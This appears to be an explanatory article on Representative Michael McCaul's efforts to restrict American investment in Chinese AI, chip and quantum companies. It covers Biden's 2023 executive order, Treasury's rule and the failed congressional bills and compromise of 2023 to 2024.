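# Michael McCaul and US Limits on Investment in Chinese AI and Semiconductors

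## The 2023 executive order and McCaul's response

Michael McCaul is a Republican congressman from Texas who has pressed for years to stop Americans from investing in Chinese AI, semiconductor and quantum companies. He chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee from January 2023 to January 2025, and left the post because he chose not to seek a waiver of his party's rules, Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported. He remains in the House as the committee's chairman emeritus and will leave when his term ends in January 2027, according to Fox 26 Houston's *U.S. Rep. Michael McCaul will not seek re-election*.

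Outbound investment is money that US persons put into companies or projects abroad. The US government has much longer experience with export controls, which govern the goods, software and technology that leave the country, and with screening inbound investment. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, has done that screening since 1975, according to FDD's *Biden Establishes Review Process to Regulate China-Bound Investment in Key Industries* (2023). Neither system does much about a California venture fund that buys a fifth of a Beijing chip designer, for example, because no controlled product crosses a border and no foreigner acquires anything American.

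Even if China has plenty of its own money, the usual argument for limiting American investment is that the money matters less than the management help, contacts and access to talent that come with it. An American investor's reputation also makes the next round of financing easier. McCaul told his committee in November 2023 that export controls can keep technology from China but cannot stop an investor from using "their know-how, network, and money" to build up a Chinese giant. Treasury also argued that export controls lose their force if American investors help Chinese firms learn to make at home what the controls deny them.

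### The idea before the order, 2020 to 2022

McCaul traces his interest in the issue to Mike Pompeo, secretary of state in the first Trump administration. In January 2024 remarks, which the committee published as *Chairman McCaul Delivers Remarks at Full Committee Hearing* (2024), he said Pompeo had urged him in 2020 to stop the flow of US money into national security sectors in China.

Congress considered adding a review of outbound deals when it overhauled CFIUS in 2018, but left it out. In November 2020, the Trump administration restricted investment only in Chinese companies named on a list, and Biden replaced that order with a similar one in June 2021. This history comes from *President Biden Issues Executive Order Restricting Outbound Investment in National Security Technologies* (2023), an article in the *American Journal of International Law*.

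The most ambitious attempt was the National Critical Capabilities Defense Act, which Senators Bob Casey, a Pennsylvania Democrat, and John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, introduced with four other senators in May 2021 (U.S. Senate, *To require reviews of United States investment in foreign countries*, 2021). It would have created a committee of federal agencies, similar to CFIUS but for outgoing business, that could review planned activities in countries such as China and recommend that the president block them. Hanke, Berkowitz and Ha write in *As US-China Rivalry Intensifies, Congress Pushes to Further Decouple* that the revised draft of June 2022, though meant to be more focused, would still have required companies to give 45 days' notice before investing, moving production or sharing know-how in a long list of industries, including batteries, critical minerals and pharmaceuticals as well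 as chips and AI. The House passed the original bill in February 2022 as part of a larger package on competition with China, but negotiators then dropped it from what became the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories.

McCaul seems to have played a modest part in this. Bill Pascrell, Rosa DeLauro, Victoria Spartz and Brian Fitzpatrick introduced the House version, according to Insider NJ's *Pascrell, DeLauro, Spartz, Fitzpatrick Introduce Major Legislation*. McCaul apparently supported the bill by June 2022, since Hanke and colleagues link to a joint statement on the revised draft whose web title lists him alongside the sponsors. But he is not among the eight signers of the *Letter to President Biden on Outbound Investment Executive Action*, in which Casey, Cornyn and their allies asked the president to act without waiting for Congress.

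### What Biden ordered

On August 9, 2023, Biden (2023), in *Addressing United States Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products*, declared a national emergency and invoked the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president restrict foreign transactions during such an emergency. He identified a threat from the progress of "countries of concern" in technologies critical to their military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, and said some American investment risked making it worse. Using IEEPA let him act without a vote in Congress, but it made the restrictions depend on an emergency that a president has to renew every year and that a successor can end.

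The order covers three sectors: semiconductors and microelectronics, quantum information technologies, and artificial intelligence. It refers to countries in the plural, but its annex lists only China, including Hong Kong and Macau.

Biden told Treasury to write two kinds of rules for those sectors. One would require investors to notify the government of deals that "may contribute" to the threat. The other would ban deals that pose a "particularly acute" threat because they could significantly advance Chinese military or surveillance capabilities. Treasury still had to decide which deals fell under each rule, so no investment became illegal on the day Biden signed the order.

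The order limited Treasury's authority in two ways relevant to McCaul's comments. Treasury could add or remove technologies within the three sectors, but only the president could add a fourth sector. Treasury could force an investor to sell a stake only if the investor had made a prohibited deal after the new rules took effect.

### How Treasury's rule works

Treasury published an advance notice on the day of the order, a full draft in June 2024 and the final rule in October 2024. The resulting Outbound Investment Security Program took effect on January 2, 2025. White & Case's *NDAA for FY 2026 and the impending changes* explains that the program still operates under the 2024 rule because the COINS Act of December 2025 changes nothing until Treasury issues new regulations.

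Under the program, investors have to work out for themselves whether a deal is illegal, reportable or neither. They have up to 30 days after a reportable deal closes to file a report, and may receive only an electronic receipt in response. The program is sometimes called a "reverse CFIUS", which is misleading because Treasury does not review and approve deals.

The U.S. Department of the Treasury's regulation, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), binds every US citizen and permanent resident wherever they live, every company organized under US law along with its foreign branches, and anyone physically in the United States. An American parent company must also take "all reasonable steps" to keep the foreign entities it controls out of prohibited deals, and must report any reportable deals those entities make. An American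 executive at a Singapore fund, for example, may not approve a deal that would be illegal for an American to make, but the fund can proceed if the executive recuses themselves.

The other party to the deal must be a Chinese person or company that does one of the listed kinds of work. Companies outside China also count if Chinese owners hold at least half of them, or if they have a stake in such a business and get most of their revenue or profit from it. Not knowing this about the other party is only a limited defence, because Treasury considers what the investor could have learned through "a reasonable and diligent inquiry". The rule covers purchases of shares, convertible debt, joint ventures, new facilities in China and some stakes in foreign funds.

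The table gives the main lines for each technology. Training compute means the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

| Work done by the Chinese company | Investment banned | Investment reportable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI, by use | Systems designed exclusively, or intended, for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Other systems designed for those uses; systems intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or control of robots |
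| AI, by training compute | Above 10^25 operations, or above 10^24 if the training data are primarily biological sequences | Above 10^23 operations |
| Chip design | Chips at or above the performance level in entry 3A090.a of the US export control list; chips for operation at 4.5 kelvin or below | All other integrated circuits |
| Chip fabrication | Logic chips at 16/14 nanometers or below, or with non-planar transistors; NAND memory with 128 or more layers; DRAM at 18 nanometers or below; some special types | All other integrated circuits |
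| Chip packaging | Advanced (2.5D and 3D) packaging | All other packaging |
| Chip tools | Design software; equipment for volume fabrication or advanced packaging; items exclusively for extreme ultraviolet lithography | None |
| Quantum | Quantum computers and their critical components; certain sensors and networks | None |

The rules treat the three sectors differently. They cover almost all investment in semiconductors, since investment in a company that designs even a simple chip must at least be reported. They ban investment in all of the listed quantum work. In AI, a Chinese company can take American money without anyone filing a form if its model took less than 10^23 operations to train and is not intended for military, surveillance or other listed uses. If an ordinary commercial model took between 10^23 and 10^25 operations, investment is legal but must be reported. A company that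 builds a product on someone else's model is covered only if it does development work on the model itself, such as substantive modification. Most fine-tuning that a firm does strictly for its own internal, non-commercial use is exempt.

The program restricts investment mainly by sector, but it also uses blacklists. An investment that would otherwise only have to be reported is illegal if the Chinese company is on one of several US government blacklists, such as the Commerce Department's Entity List.

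The program has large exceptions. The biggest covers publicly traded securities, on any exchange in any country, and US-registered mutual funds and index funds. The program therefore allows an American to buy shares in a listed Chinese chipmaker, provided the purchase brings no rights beyond the standard protections of a minority shareholder. Passive investors in a private fund are exempt if they commit no more than $2 million, or if they have a binding promise that the fund will not use their money for a covered deal. Treasury also exempted money promised under binding commitments made before January 2, 2025, and dealings between an American parent and a foreign entity it controls that continue work the entity was already doing. Treasury can waive the rules for a particular deal in the national interest.

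IEEPA sets the penalties for violations. The maximum civil penalty is the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. Willful violators face fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Treasury can also void a prohibited deal or force the investor to sell.

Treasury assumed that only about 180 investors would file a total of 318 notifications a year, at a total cost of $3.5 million to $8.3 million. It had considered covering whole sectors, such as all AI regardless of use, but decided against it because the economic cost would be "significantly greater" and the rule would cover civilian products with no security consequences.

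### "Half measures"

McCaul responded on the day of the order, more than a year before Treasury settled these thresholds. In his statement, published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee as *McCaul on Executive Order Curbing US Tech Investment in China* (2023), he began by saying he was "pleased to see" the administration restrict new investments, but objected that it had left out existing investments and sectors such as biotechnology and energy. He accused the administration of "appeasing industry at the cost of national security" and complained of "half measures that are taking too long to develop and go into effect".

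McCaul was mostly right on the facts. The order does not affect existing stakes, and the final rule also protected some money that investors had promised but not yet paid. The restrictions do not cover energy, nor do they cover biotechnology as a sector, although the lower compute threshold for models trained on biological data affects part of it. His complaint about delay held up best. The White House expected the restrictions to begin in early 2024, but they began in January 2025, almost seventeen months after Biden signed the order.

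The charge of "appeasing industry" is harder to judge. Businesses had lobbied heavily on the issue, and many comments on Treasury's first notice asked for a targeted program. But the administration had its own reasons for a narrow order and stated them openly. The White House described its approach as a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for a small set of technologies. The Washington Examiner's *Biden's order to limit US investment in Chinese tech labeled too tentative* presented that statement alongside McCaul's criticism. Officials called the order "a national security action, not an economic one" and stressed that the United States remained committed to open investment.

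Peter Harrell, who had worked on international economics in Biden's White House, made a more practical case at McCaul's hearing in January 2024, printed as *Examining the Flow of U.S. Money Into China's Military Might* (2024). He argued that regulating investment by sector was new and that agencies and companies would need time to build expertise. He said a law covering many more sectors could force Treasury to restart its rulemaking and overburden the agencies, and that Congress could add technologies later.

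The other witness, Matthew Pottinger, a deputy national security advisor under Trump, took a position close to McCaul's August statement and in places went further. He wanted Congress to extend the limits to existing deals, biotechnology, some green energy technologies, and shares in publicly listed companies.

The two witnesses, Harrell and Pottinger, disagreed about how much to cover at the start, but their points of agreement are probably more important. Both preferred rules for whole sectors to a list of bad companies. Harrell gave the example of SenseTime, a Chinese surveillance firm that attracted American investment as early as 2017. The US government understood only in 2019 that SenseTime was taking part in surveillance in Xinjiang, so a list would have come two years too late. Harrell also thought that the order needed a statute behind it to make the restrictions permanent.

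McCaul sounded warmer about the order by the end of 2023. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman McCaul Delivers Remarks Restricting Outbound U.S. Investment into Chinese Companies* (2023) quotes him telling colleagues on November 29 that he had been "pleased to see" the order "after working with" Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Alan Estevez, the head of her department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security. He gave no details of that work, so it is hard to tell how much influence he had. He had not necessarily changed his mind, since he had also begun with "pleased to see" in August. In November, though, he was asking the committee to approve the McCaul–Meeks bill, his measure with the committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, and he cited the order as proof that the administration "obviously supports" restrictions on outbound investment.

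## McCaul's own bill and how it would have worked

McCaul and Meeks introduced H.R. 6349 on November 9, 2023, three months after Biden signed the executive order. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote on November 29, and ProPublica's *H.R.6349* (2023) lists 16 cosponsors, nine Republicans and seven Democrats. In remarks the committee published, McCaul called it "the strongest bill to counter the [Chinese Communist Party] I've seen". He later described the committee's approval as unanimous. A voice vote leaves no record of how each member voted, though, and at the January 2024 hearing two Republicans on the committee, Andy Barr and Warren Davidson, argued for relying more on sanctions.

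### The gap in export controls

McCaul's main reason for the bill was that export controls stop technology but not an investor's money, know-how and contacts. Harrell gave the clearest example in the hearing record printed by the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Since October 2022, the United States had barred companies from sending China the tools and designs for high-end chips, and China had responded by trying to develop its own. Harrell said an American venture capitalist could not ship a chip tool to China but could put $20 million into a Chinese start-up trying to build the same tool. The investor could then help the start-up recruit talent and make contacts in the industry. Export controls do not cover this help or the investment because the investor sends no controlled technology. Harrell added that export control law, even after Congress reformed it in 2018, was poorly suited to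 stopping money that moves without technology.

Pottinger thought export controls also came too late. He called them "a lagging indicator" because the US government can take a long time to notice a new technology in China, and by then Chinese military and intelligence agencies may be ready to use it. Limits on investment could apply while the company developing it was still small.

Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, doubted that withholding the money would achieve much. He said China's trade surplus with the United States was about a third of a trillion dollars a year, and "if it is a good investment, the Chinese have $20 million." He is probably right that a promising start-up could replace the money. But he agreed with Harrell about the advice that comes with investment. He recalled that American satellite companies launching on Chinese rockets had given China good technical advice, because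 neither they nor their insurers wanted the rockets to blow up. Sherman therefore wanted to outlaw investment that brings control or expertise, and he praised the bill.

If the cash is replaceable, the case for the bill depends on how much American help is worth, which no one at the hearing could quantify. Madeleine Dean, a Pennsylvania Democrat, asked whether anyone had calculated how much outbound investment had harmed security. Harrell knew of no public figure. He said the Biden administration had catalogued many harmful investments while he worked there, but confidentiality rules kept him from sharing the analysis. The public evidence therefore consists mostly of individual cases such as SenseTime.

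### What the text would do

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Preventing Adversaries from Developing Critical Capabilities Act* (2023) lists five sectors: semiconductors and microelectronics, artificial intelligence, quantum information science, hypersonics (missiles and aircraft that travel above five times the speed of sound), and high-performance computing. It applies to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and to Russia, Iran and North Korea. The president could add other countries if necessary to prevent evasion.

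The bill would give the president a year after it became law to publish two lists of technologies within the five sectors, and no investment would be illegal until the lists were published. Americans could not invest in technologies on the first list, which would cover those that may pose a "particularly acute threat" if one of the four countries developed or acquired them. They could invest in technologies on the second list, which would cover those that may pose a lesser threat, but would have to notify the government. The president would review both lists every year.

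Final regulations would have been due within 180 days of the first lists. The duty to notify would have begun after 90 days, so investors might have had to file reports before the government finished defining what they had to report.

The bill defines the activities it covers broadly. An American would be engaging in one by:

- buying shares, or a right to future shares, in a company from one of the four countries, or contributing capital to it, in order to make a profit
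- lending to such a company in return for governance rights like those of a shareholder
- setting up a wholly owned subsidiary in one of the countries to design, test or make products in a covered sector
- forming a joint venture, or agreeing to do joint research that may include sharing intellectual property
- gaining a board seat, even as an observer, or an executive role or influence over operations
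- entering a new arrangement to supply or support the company, or to provide services such as finance, marketing or maintenance
- knowingly directing a foreigner's deal that would be covered if an American made it.

The items on joint research, supply and services go well beyond Treasury's later rule, which deals mainly with stakes, loans, joint ventures and new facilities. They also fit McCaul's argument best, because they cover help an American might give without buying anything. But the president could exempt "any ordinary or administrative business transaction", and a broad definition of that phrase could exempt most supply and service contracts.

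Investors would have to report a deal within 14 days of completing it. The government would check that the notice was complete, but would not approve or reject the deal. It would also have to set up a process for finding unreported deals. The notices would not be public, but Congress would get a yearly list broken down by sector, activity, company and country.

The bill would let the president use IEEPA's powers and penalties against anyone who made a banned deal, failed to report on time or gave false information. The president could waive the rules for an activity in the national interest, but would have to notify several congressional committees within 48 hours and explain why.

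### The $20 million investor

The bill would clearly cover Harrell's investor, because the investor is buying a stake in a Chinese semiconductor start-up to make a profit. It would also cover any board seat that came with the stake.

If chip tools were on the president's list of acute threats, the investment would be illegal. If they were on the president's other list, the investor could go ahead but would have to report the deal within two weeks of completing it. If they were on neither list, the bill would require nothing.

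The executive order eventually produced the same result through Treasury's 2024 rule, which bans investment in Chinese companies that develop equipment for volume chip fabrication. The bill would make more difference if the American put in no money and only agreed to help the start-up with research or marketing. But if the start-up later went public, the bill's exemption for publicly traded securities would apparently let the same investor buy $20 million of its shares.

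### What the bill adds to the executive order

The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2024) describes H.R. 6349 as the proposal closest to the Biden administration's approach. The table compares the bill with Biden's order and the Treasury rule implementing that order.

| | Executive order and Treasury rule | McCaul–Meeks bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
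| Legal basis | A national emergency that the president must renew every year | A permanent law |
| Countries | China | China, Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| Sectors | Semiconductors, quantum, AI | The same three, plus hypersonics and high-performance computing |
| Agency in charge | Treasury | Any agency the president chooses |
| Deadline for notices | 30 days after closing | 14 days after completion |
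| People covered | US citizens and permanent residents, US companies, anyone in the United States | US citizens and permanent residents, US companies |
| Waivers | Treasury decides | The president decides and must tell Congress |

In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul, Meeks Introduce Bill to Restrict Outbound Investment* (2023), McCaul and Meeks emphasized the extra countries and sectors their bill covered. The extra countries probably matter less than they seem to, because US sanctions already barred nearly all American investment in Iran and North Korea and new investment in Russia.

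Hypersonics is a more significant addition, but the hearing produced little evidence that American investors had helped China in that field. Pottinger's example was American scientists presenting their latest findings at conferences in China. He thought earlier export controls would have helped, but said only that investment restrictions "might have".

A permanent law seems more valuable than either of those additions. Harrell compared the bill to the history of CFIUS, which began as executive action and later gained a basis in law. Pottinger told the committee that courts would give a statute more weight than a president's order, and that officials would be less afraid of lawsuits from the companies they restricted. Treasury's program survived the change of president in January 2025, but the order did not guarantee that it would.

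The bill would also authorize $25 million a year for two years and let the lead agency hire at least 25 people outside the usual civil service procedures. It would require the State Department to press allies to adopt similar rules. Americans could buy stakes in companies based in an allied country if the president judged that country's program comparable.

Even so, the bill would leave the most important decisions to the president. It says that some technologies in the five sectors pose an acute threat and that the president "should" identify them, but does not name any. Unlike Treasury's later rules, it sets no thresholds for AI training compute or chip performance. A president who wanted a weak program could have published short lists.

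The bill might not have been faster than the order either, although McCaul had complained in August about measures "taking too long". If it had become law at the end of 2023, its final rules would not have been due until mid-2025, several months after Treasury's program took effect. The president could have moved sooner by building on Treasury's work, as Harrell hoped.

### "One dollar or one billion dollars"

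On the day of the committee vote, McCaul said Americans should stay out of these high-tech areas "whether it's one dollar or one billion dollars". But his bill exempted deals below a size the president would choose, passive investments in private funds below a second limit, also chosen by the president, and publicly traded securities of any value. Treasury later exempted publicly traded shares only if they gave the investor no more than a minority shareholder's standard rights, a condition the bill's exemption lacks.

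The bill also did little about two of McCaul's August complaints about Biden's order. It would not have required anyone to sell an existing stake, and it would have exempted money that investors committed under binding agreements before the regulations took effect, so they could have used the months before then to sign new ones. The five sectors did not include biotechnology or energy, though the bill would have required an annual assessment of whether to change the list.

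The exemption for traded shares is easier to defend than McCaul's remark suggests. Someone who buys a few shares from another investor on a stock exchange gives the company no new money and probably no advice. The Congressional Research Service notes that Treasury said in June 2024 it was aiming at investments likely to convey both capital and intangible benefits. If the danger comes from know-how and contacts, it makes sense to exempt small purchases of listed shares. That reasoning does not explain why the bill left out biotechnology, where a venture investor can be just as helpful as in chips.

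Harrell defended starting with a few sectors mostly on the basis of what agencies and companies could handle. He also saw risks in other technologies, and at one point included "certain parts of the green technology revolution" among the areas where the United States needed to keep its edge. But he said that defining AI had been one of the hardest parts of preparing Biden's order, because officials wanted to cover advanced models and surveillance systems without stopping investment in a Chinese hotel's customer service chatbot. Officials would have to do similar work to define each new sector.

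He also pointed to South Korea and Taiwan, which had limited their companies' semiconductor investments in China at little cost and still had some of the world's most successful chipmakers. The comparison supports a targeted program, but Harrell said that those limits covered only the most advanced technology and that the United States needed broader limits.

In his written testimony, Pottinger (2024) argued for covering "all strategic and military technologies". He suggested using the White House list of critical technologies, which includes biotechnology, green energy, directed energy weapons, space, advanced manufacturing and robotics. He also wanted Congress to consider banning investments that would otherwise only have to be reported. His reason was that private companies in China are not really independent, since Communist Party officials sit inside them and the law requires them to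 help the intelligence services. That argument could justify banning investment in almost any Chinese company, so it does not help much in deciding which sectors to cover.

Pottinger's examples make a stronger case, because the bill would not have affected most of them. Goldman Sachs and Sequoia Capital China had already invested in 4Paradigm, an AI company that reportedly sold the Chinese military software for battalion command decisions, and Walden International had invested in Biren, a chip designer on the Commerce Department's Entity List. The bill would not have undone these investments. It could have stopped new ones in Biren while that company was private, but its exemption for publicly traded securities would have let Americans keep buying shares in 4Paradigm, which had listed in Hong Kong in September 2023. Pottinger also named Microsoft's research lab in Beijing, whose researchers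 wrote three AI papers with a Chinese military university in 2018. Microsoft could have kept paying for the lab, because the bill exempts transfers of funds from an American parent company to its Chinese subsidiary. His other examples included the drone maker DJI, whose main business is not in one of the five sectors.

McCaul did not take up Pottinger's proposed additions at the hearing. He defended the five sectors as the ones that feed directly into China's military. The narrower list may have helped him keep Democratic support, since Meeks praised the restrictions as "carefully tailored" and said H.R. 6349 was the only bill that struck the right balance between security and open investment.

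## The dispute with the Financial Services Committee, 2023 to 2024

Two weeks before Biden signed the 2023 executive order, the Senate voted 91 to 6 to add its own rule on outbound investment to the annual defense policy bill. Cornyn and Casey, whose plan for government reviews had failed in 2022, now sought only to require notification, without banning any deals. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *Congress Takes a Step Forward on Outbound Investment* (2023), Americans would have had to notify the government 14 days before closing certain deals in China and other countries of concern. The rule would have covered semiconductors, AI, quantum technology, hypersonics, satellite communications and some laser scanning systems.

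Patrick McHenry, a North Carolina Republican who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, opposed even this. He called investment screening "weaker" than sanctions on Chinese companies, and he objected to sector rules like those in the McCaul–Meeks bill for the same reason. The bill never reached a vote of the full House.

### Which committee was in charge

House rules divide foreign economic policy between the two committees. Foreign Affairs handles export controls, international economic policy and trading with the enemy, and bills that rely on IEEPA usually go there. Financial Services handles international finance, securities markets and defense production, including the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives CFIUS its powers to screen inbound investment. A bill on outbound investment could plausibly go to either committee, depending on how its sponsors drafted it. McCaul's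 bill relied on IEEPA and went to Foreign Affairs.

McHenry argued that the Senate's measure belonged under his own committee's jurisdiction. On November 29, the day Foreign Affairs approved the McCaul–Meeks bill, he and six Republican colleagues wrote to the leaders of the Armed Services committees that the measure "was appropriately referred" to Financial Services (House Financial Services Committee, 2023). Five of the seven signers, including Andy Barr of Kentucky, also sat on McCaul's committee, so McCaul faced the same opposition there.

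The choice of committee could also affect which agency ran the program. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican who signed the letter, said at McCaul's January 2024 hearing that the most effective sanctions still came from Treasury. He worried about giving the job to a department without that experience, such as State. McCaul's bill would have let the president choose any agency.

Before McCaul had a bill, McHenry argued in an October 2022 letter to Biden's national security advisor that a lasting policy needed ordinary committee work rather than an emergency order (House Financial Services Committee, 2022). He pointed to the 2018 reforms of CFIUS and export controls, which the House had passed by 400 to 2.

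### Sanctions or sector rules

McHenry and Barr's alternative was H.R. 760, Barr's Chinese Military and Surveillance Company Sanctions Act, which the Financial Services Committee had approved unanimously. In their 2023 letter, they said the bill would impose full blocking sanctions on companies in China's defense sector, including Huawei, Hikvision, SenseTime and the chipmaker SMIC. Such sanctions freeze a company's US assets and bar almost all dealings with it. The bill would also require the government to assess the Chinese companies on several other US blacklists.

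Barr described the bill a little differently in the hearing record printed by the House Foreign Affairs Committee. He said it would make Treasury explain to Congress every year why it was not imposing full blocking sanctions on a company such as Hikvision. That suggests Treasury could still have declined to impose them.

Barr argued for sanctions on the grounds that investors are only one source of a company's money. When Barr questioned him, Pottinger agreed that a sector rule would not necessarily stop Beijing's subsidies and would not stop a company's sales or its investment from other countries. Full blocking sanctions would reach further because they also affect foreigners who deal with the company.

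French Hill, an Arkansas Republican on both committees, looked at how companies had fared on the investment blacklist that Trump started in 2020. Hikvision's revenue had grown 30 percent since it was blacklisted, and China Mobile's share price had risen 67 percent. Hill's figures suggest that losing American investors does little harm to a large company with customers. They are weaker evidence about start-ups, which may have no revenue and depend on investors for advice as well as cash.

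McCaul replied that a Chinese company could escape a list by changing its name. He said Estevez, the Commerce Department's export control chief, had told him a sanctioned company could have a new name the next day. Barr answered that Treasury's sanctions office could work with the intelligence agencies to keep the list current. Treasury automatically extends blocking sanctions to any company at least half owned by sanctioned parties, so a new subsidiary would not escape them, though a new company with different owners on paper might, at least for a while.

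McCaul's complaint about Treasury was harder to answer. He and Meeks had asked it to decide whether to sanction Hikvision for its part in surveilling Uyghurs, and Treasury had decided against it. Pottinger added that Treasury had been able to ban investment in Chinese military companies since late 2020 but, to his knowledge, had listed only 68, a tiny fraction of those involved. The number depends partly on how subsidiaries are counted. Pottinger said Trump's original order included them, which extended it from roughly 40 listed companies to about 1,100, and that Biden later dropped the requirement. Barr agreed that Treasury's letter on Hikvision was "troubling". Barr's remedy, the yearly explanation, would have made it more embarrassing for Treasury to do nothing, but might not have changed the decision.

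Treasury had reasons to hesitate. It had told the committee's staff that H.R. 760 could have "catastrophic" consequences for China, which McHenry and his colleagues took as evidence that sanctions work. But Harrell pointed out that all of China's major mobile phone operators were on the Pentagon's list of military-linked companies. Full blocking sanctions on them would leave American companies in China without phone service, while a limit on new investment would not. I think this favors McCaul, because officials will often be reluctant to impose such drastic sanctions.

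The letter also argued that Americans should sit on Chinese companies' boards, where they could spread Western standards and learn what the companies were doing. At a Financial Services subcommittee hearing on January 30, 2024, Jim Himes, a Connecticut Democrat, asked whether the witnesses would rather have a Chinese quantum company take money from a shady Belarusian investor or from an American who would get a board seat and a close look at the company. All three witnesses chose the American, according to SIFMA's *Better Investment Barriers* (2024), a summary by the securities industry's trade group. But a board seat also lets the American help the company succeed, which McCaul wanted to prevent. Full blocking sanctions would also remove Americans from the boards of the companies they hit, so the argument about board seats does not clearly favor H.R. 760.

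The opponents' better argument against sector rules was the cost of complying with them. Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, compared McCaul's approach with the conflict minerals rules, which had required his small manufacturing business to certify metal it could not trace. Harrell replied that someone investing in a Chinese AI company presumably knows it. Hill was not convinced, since AI is in almost everything, and asked whether companies would need an "army of lawyers" to work out what counted.

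The witnesses at the January 30 hearing did not all side with McHenry. Thomas Feddo, who had run investment security at Treasury, preferred sanctions because Treasury already had the staff and procedures for them. Richard Ashooh of Lam Research, which makes chip manufacturing equipment, agreed with Barr's approach but said that gaps in the law had let American money finance export-controlled technologies. Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, wanted both methods. She said lists of companies were reactive and required lengthy analysis, but could complement narrow bans on specific technologies.

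McCaul and Barr disagreed less than their bills suggest. McCaul told his own hearing he was "not opposed to sanctions", and Barr said the two approaches were not necessarily incompatible. McHenry remained harder to persuade. In the House Financial Services Committee's *McHenry Statement on Treasury's Outbound Investment Final Rule* (2024), he praised the narrow focus of the rule Treasury finished in October 2024 but said he was still "skeptical of a sectoral approach".

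### How much American money was involved

McHenry and his colleagues called it "a misconception that U.S. investors are fueling China's economic growth". Their letter noted that China was the world's largest exporter of capital and might have $6 trillion in foreign exchange reserves, and that American venture capital in China had fallen to a ten-year low. These figures are good evidence that China as a whole is not short of money, but they do not show who was financing its AI and chip start-ups.

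In a December 2024 speech, *Outbound Investment Transparency*, Cornyn (2024) said that American investments in Chinese companies had a market value of $2.3 trillion at the end of 2020, including $221 billion in AI, $54 billion in military companies and $21 billion in semiconductors. He also cited an estimate that US investors accounted for 37 percent of the $110 billion that Chinese AI companies raised from 2015 to 2021.

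The two AI figures measure different things. The $221 billion is a market value, which rises with share prices and does not measure how much money Americans supplied. The 37 percent is more useful, but it seems to come from a 2023 Georgetown University study that counted the full value of every deal an American joined, so the Americans' own contribution would have been smaller.

Cornyn's figures are also hard to reconcile. He said a report by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had found that semiconductors received more than 90 percent of US investment in these sectors. But the market values he gave for American holdings were about ten times as high for AI as for semiconductors. The commission may have been counting new investment rather than the value of existing holdings.

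I still take the 37 percent seriously. Americans took part in deals worth more than a third of the money raised, which is a lot for an industry that the United States regards as a military concern. But Chinese AI companies raised most of their money without American involvement, and American venture investment had already dropped by the time Congress was debating a ban, so McHenry was probably right that a ban would not leave these companies short of money. The estimate does not measure how much they gained from American advice and contacts, which mattered more to McCaul's argument.

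The two sides drew opposite conclusions from the poor data. Feddo told the January 30 hearing that the limited data on start-up investment was one reason he doubted the need for a new program. Cornyn (2024) said in another speech, *China*, that the United States was "essentially blind" to the scale and focus of these investments, so he wanted investors to report them. Cornyn's argument seems stronger, at least as a case for notification.

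### From the defense bill to a compromise

Bloomberg News' *House Speaker Johnson Drops China Investment Curbs From Defense Bill* (2023) reported on December 1 that Speaker Mike Johnson had rejected the Senate's measure after determined opposition from McHenry. Johnson told McHenry, Barr, McCaul and two other senior Republicans to settle their differences in the first quarter of 2024. Barr expected the defense bill to leave out McHenry's cryptocurrency measures too.

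The group missed that deadline. In late May 2024, McCaul tried to attach his own bill to the next defense bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 118–36* (McCaul, 2024) kept his bill's main terms. It did not become law, because the defense bill that Congress passed in December contained no rules on outbound investment.

Johnson kept the negotiations going. On October 25, McHenry told reporters he was working with the speaker toward "some reasonable outcome", according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Continues to Seek Outbound Investment Deal*. McHenry still opposed the Cornyn–Casey proposal.

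McCaul and Barr then announced a compromise, probably in November 2024. Chris MacKenzie wrote in *ARI Endorses GOP Compromise on U.S.-China Investment*, a statement from an advocacy group, that the main change was to restrict investment in specific technologies instead of whole industrial sectors. The statement gives the day of the announcement only as a Thursday. The announcement must have come before the final defense bill appeared on the weekend of December 7, and Semafor's *Senate unveils its bid to curb US investment in China* describes weeks of exchanging drafts with the Senate after the announcement.

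The *Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act of 2024* (2024), a later draft prepared for Barr and dated December 16, shows what each side had gained by then. The table compares it with the two House bills.

| | McCaul–Meeks bill | H.R. 760 | December 16 draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main target | Technologies in five sectors, chosen by the president | Chinese defense and surveillance companies | Listed technologies in the same five sectors, and Chinese defense and surveillance companies |
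| Countries | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea | China | China |
| Main restriction | Mandatory bans on investment in the chosen technologies | Full blocking sanctions | Optional investment bans and optional full blocking sanctions |
| Publicly traded shares | Exempt | Off limits if the company is under full blocking sanctions | Exempt from the technology rules, but Americans must sell shares in blacklisted military companies within a year |

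McCaul kept his five sectors, and the draft defined the technologies in much more detail than his bill had. For AI, for example, it used Treasury's compute thresholds and also listed models that rely on advanced chips and models designed for the Chinese government. The rule on selling shares went further than anything in the McCaul–Meeks bill.

But the draft left out the other three countries and the mandatory bans he had wanted. It said Treasury "may" prohibit investment in the listed technologies. If Treasury chose not to, investors would only have to report their deals within 30 days. Semafor found that companies had quietly objected to more binding language in an earlier version.

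Barr got sanctions into the draft, though they were also optional. The draft favored his committee, Financial Services, on jurisdiction by putting the investment rules in the Defense Production Act, which the committee oversees. It also required the Treasury and Commerce secretaries to testify every year to Financial Services and the Senate Banking Committee, but not to Foreign Affairs.

### The collapse in December 2024

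Johnson and the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, both backed adding the compromise to the defense bill, but Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, kept it out, according to Semafor's *US Congress drops China investment curbs from defense bill* (2024). Three people familiar with the negotiations also told Fox News that Jeffries had demanded its removal.

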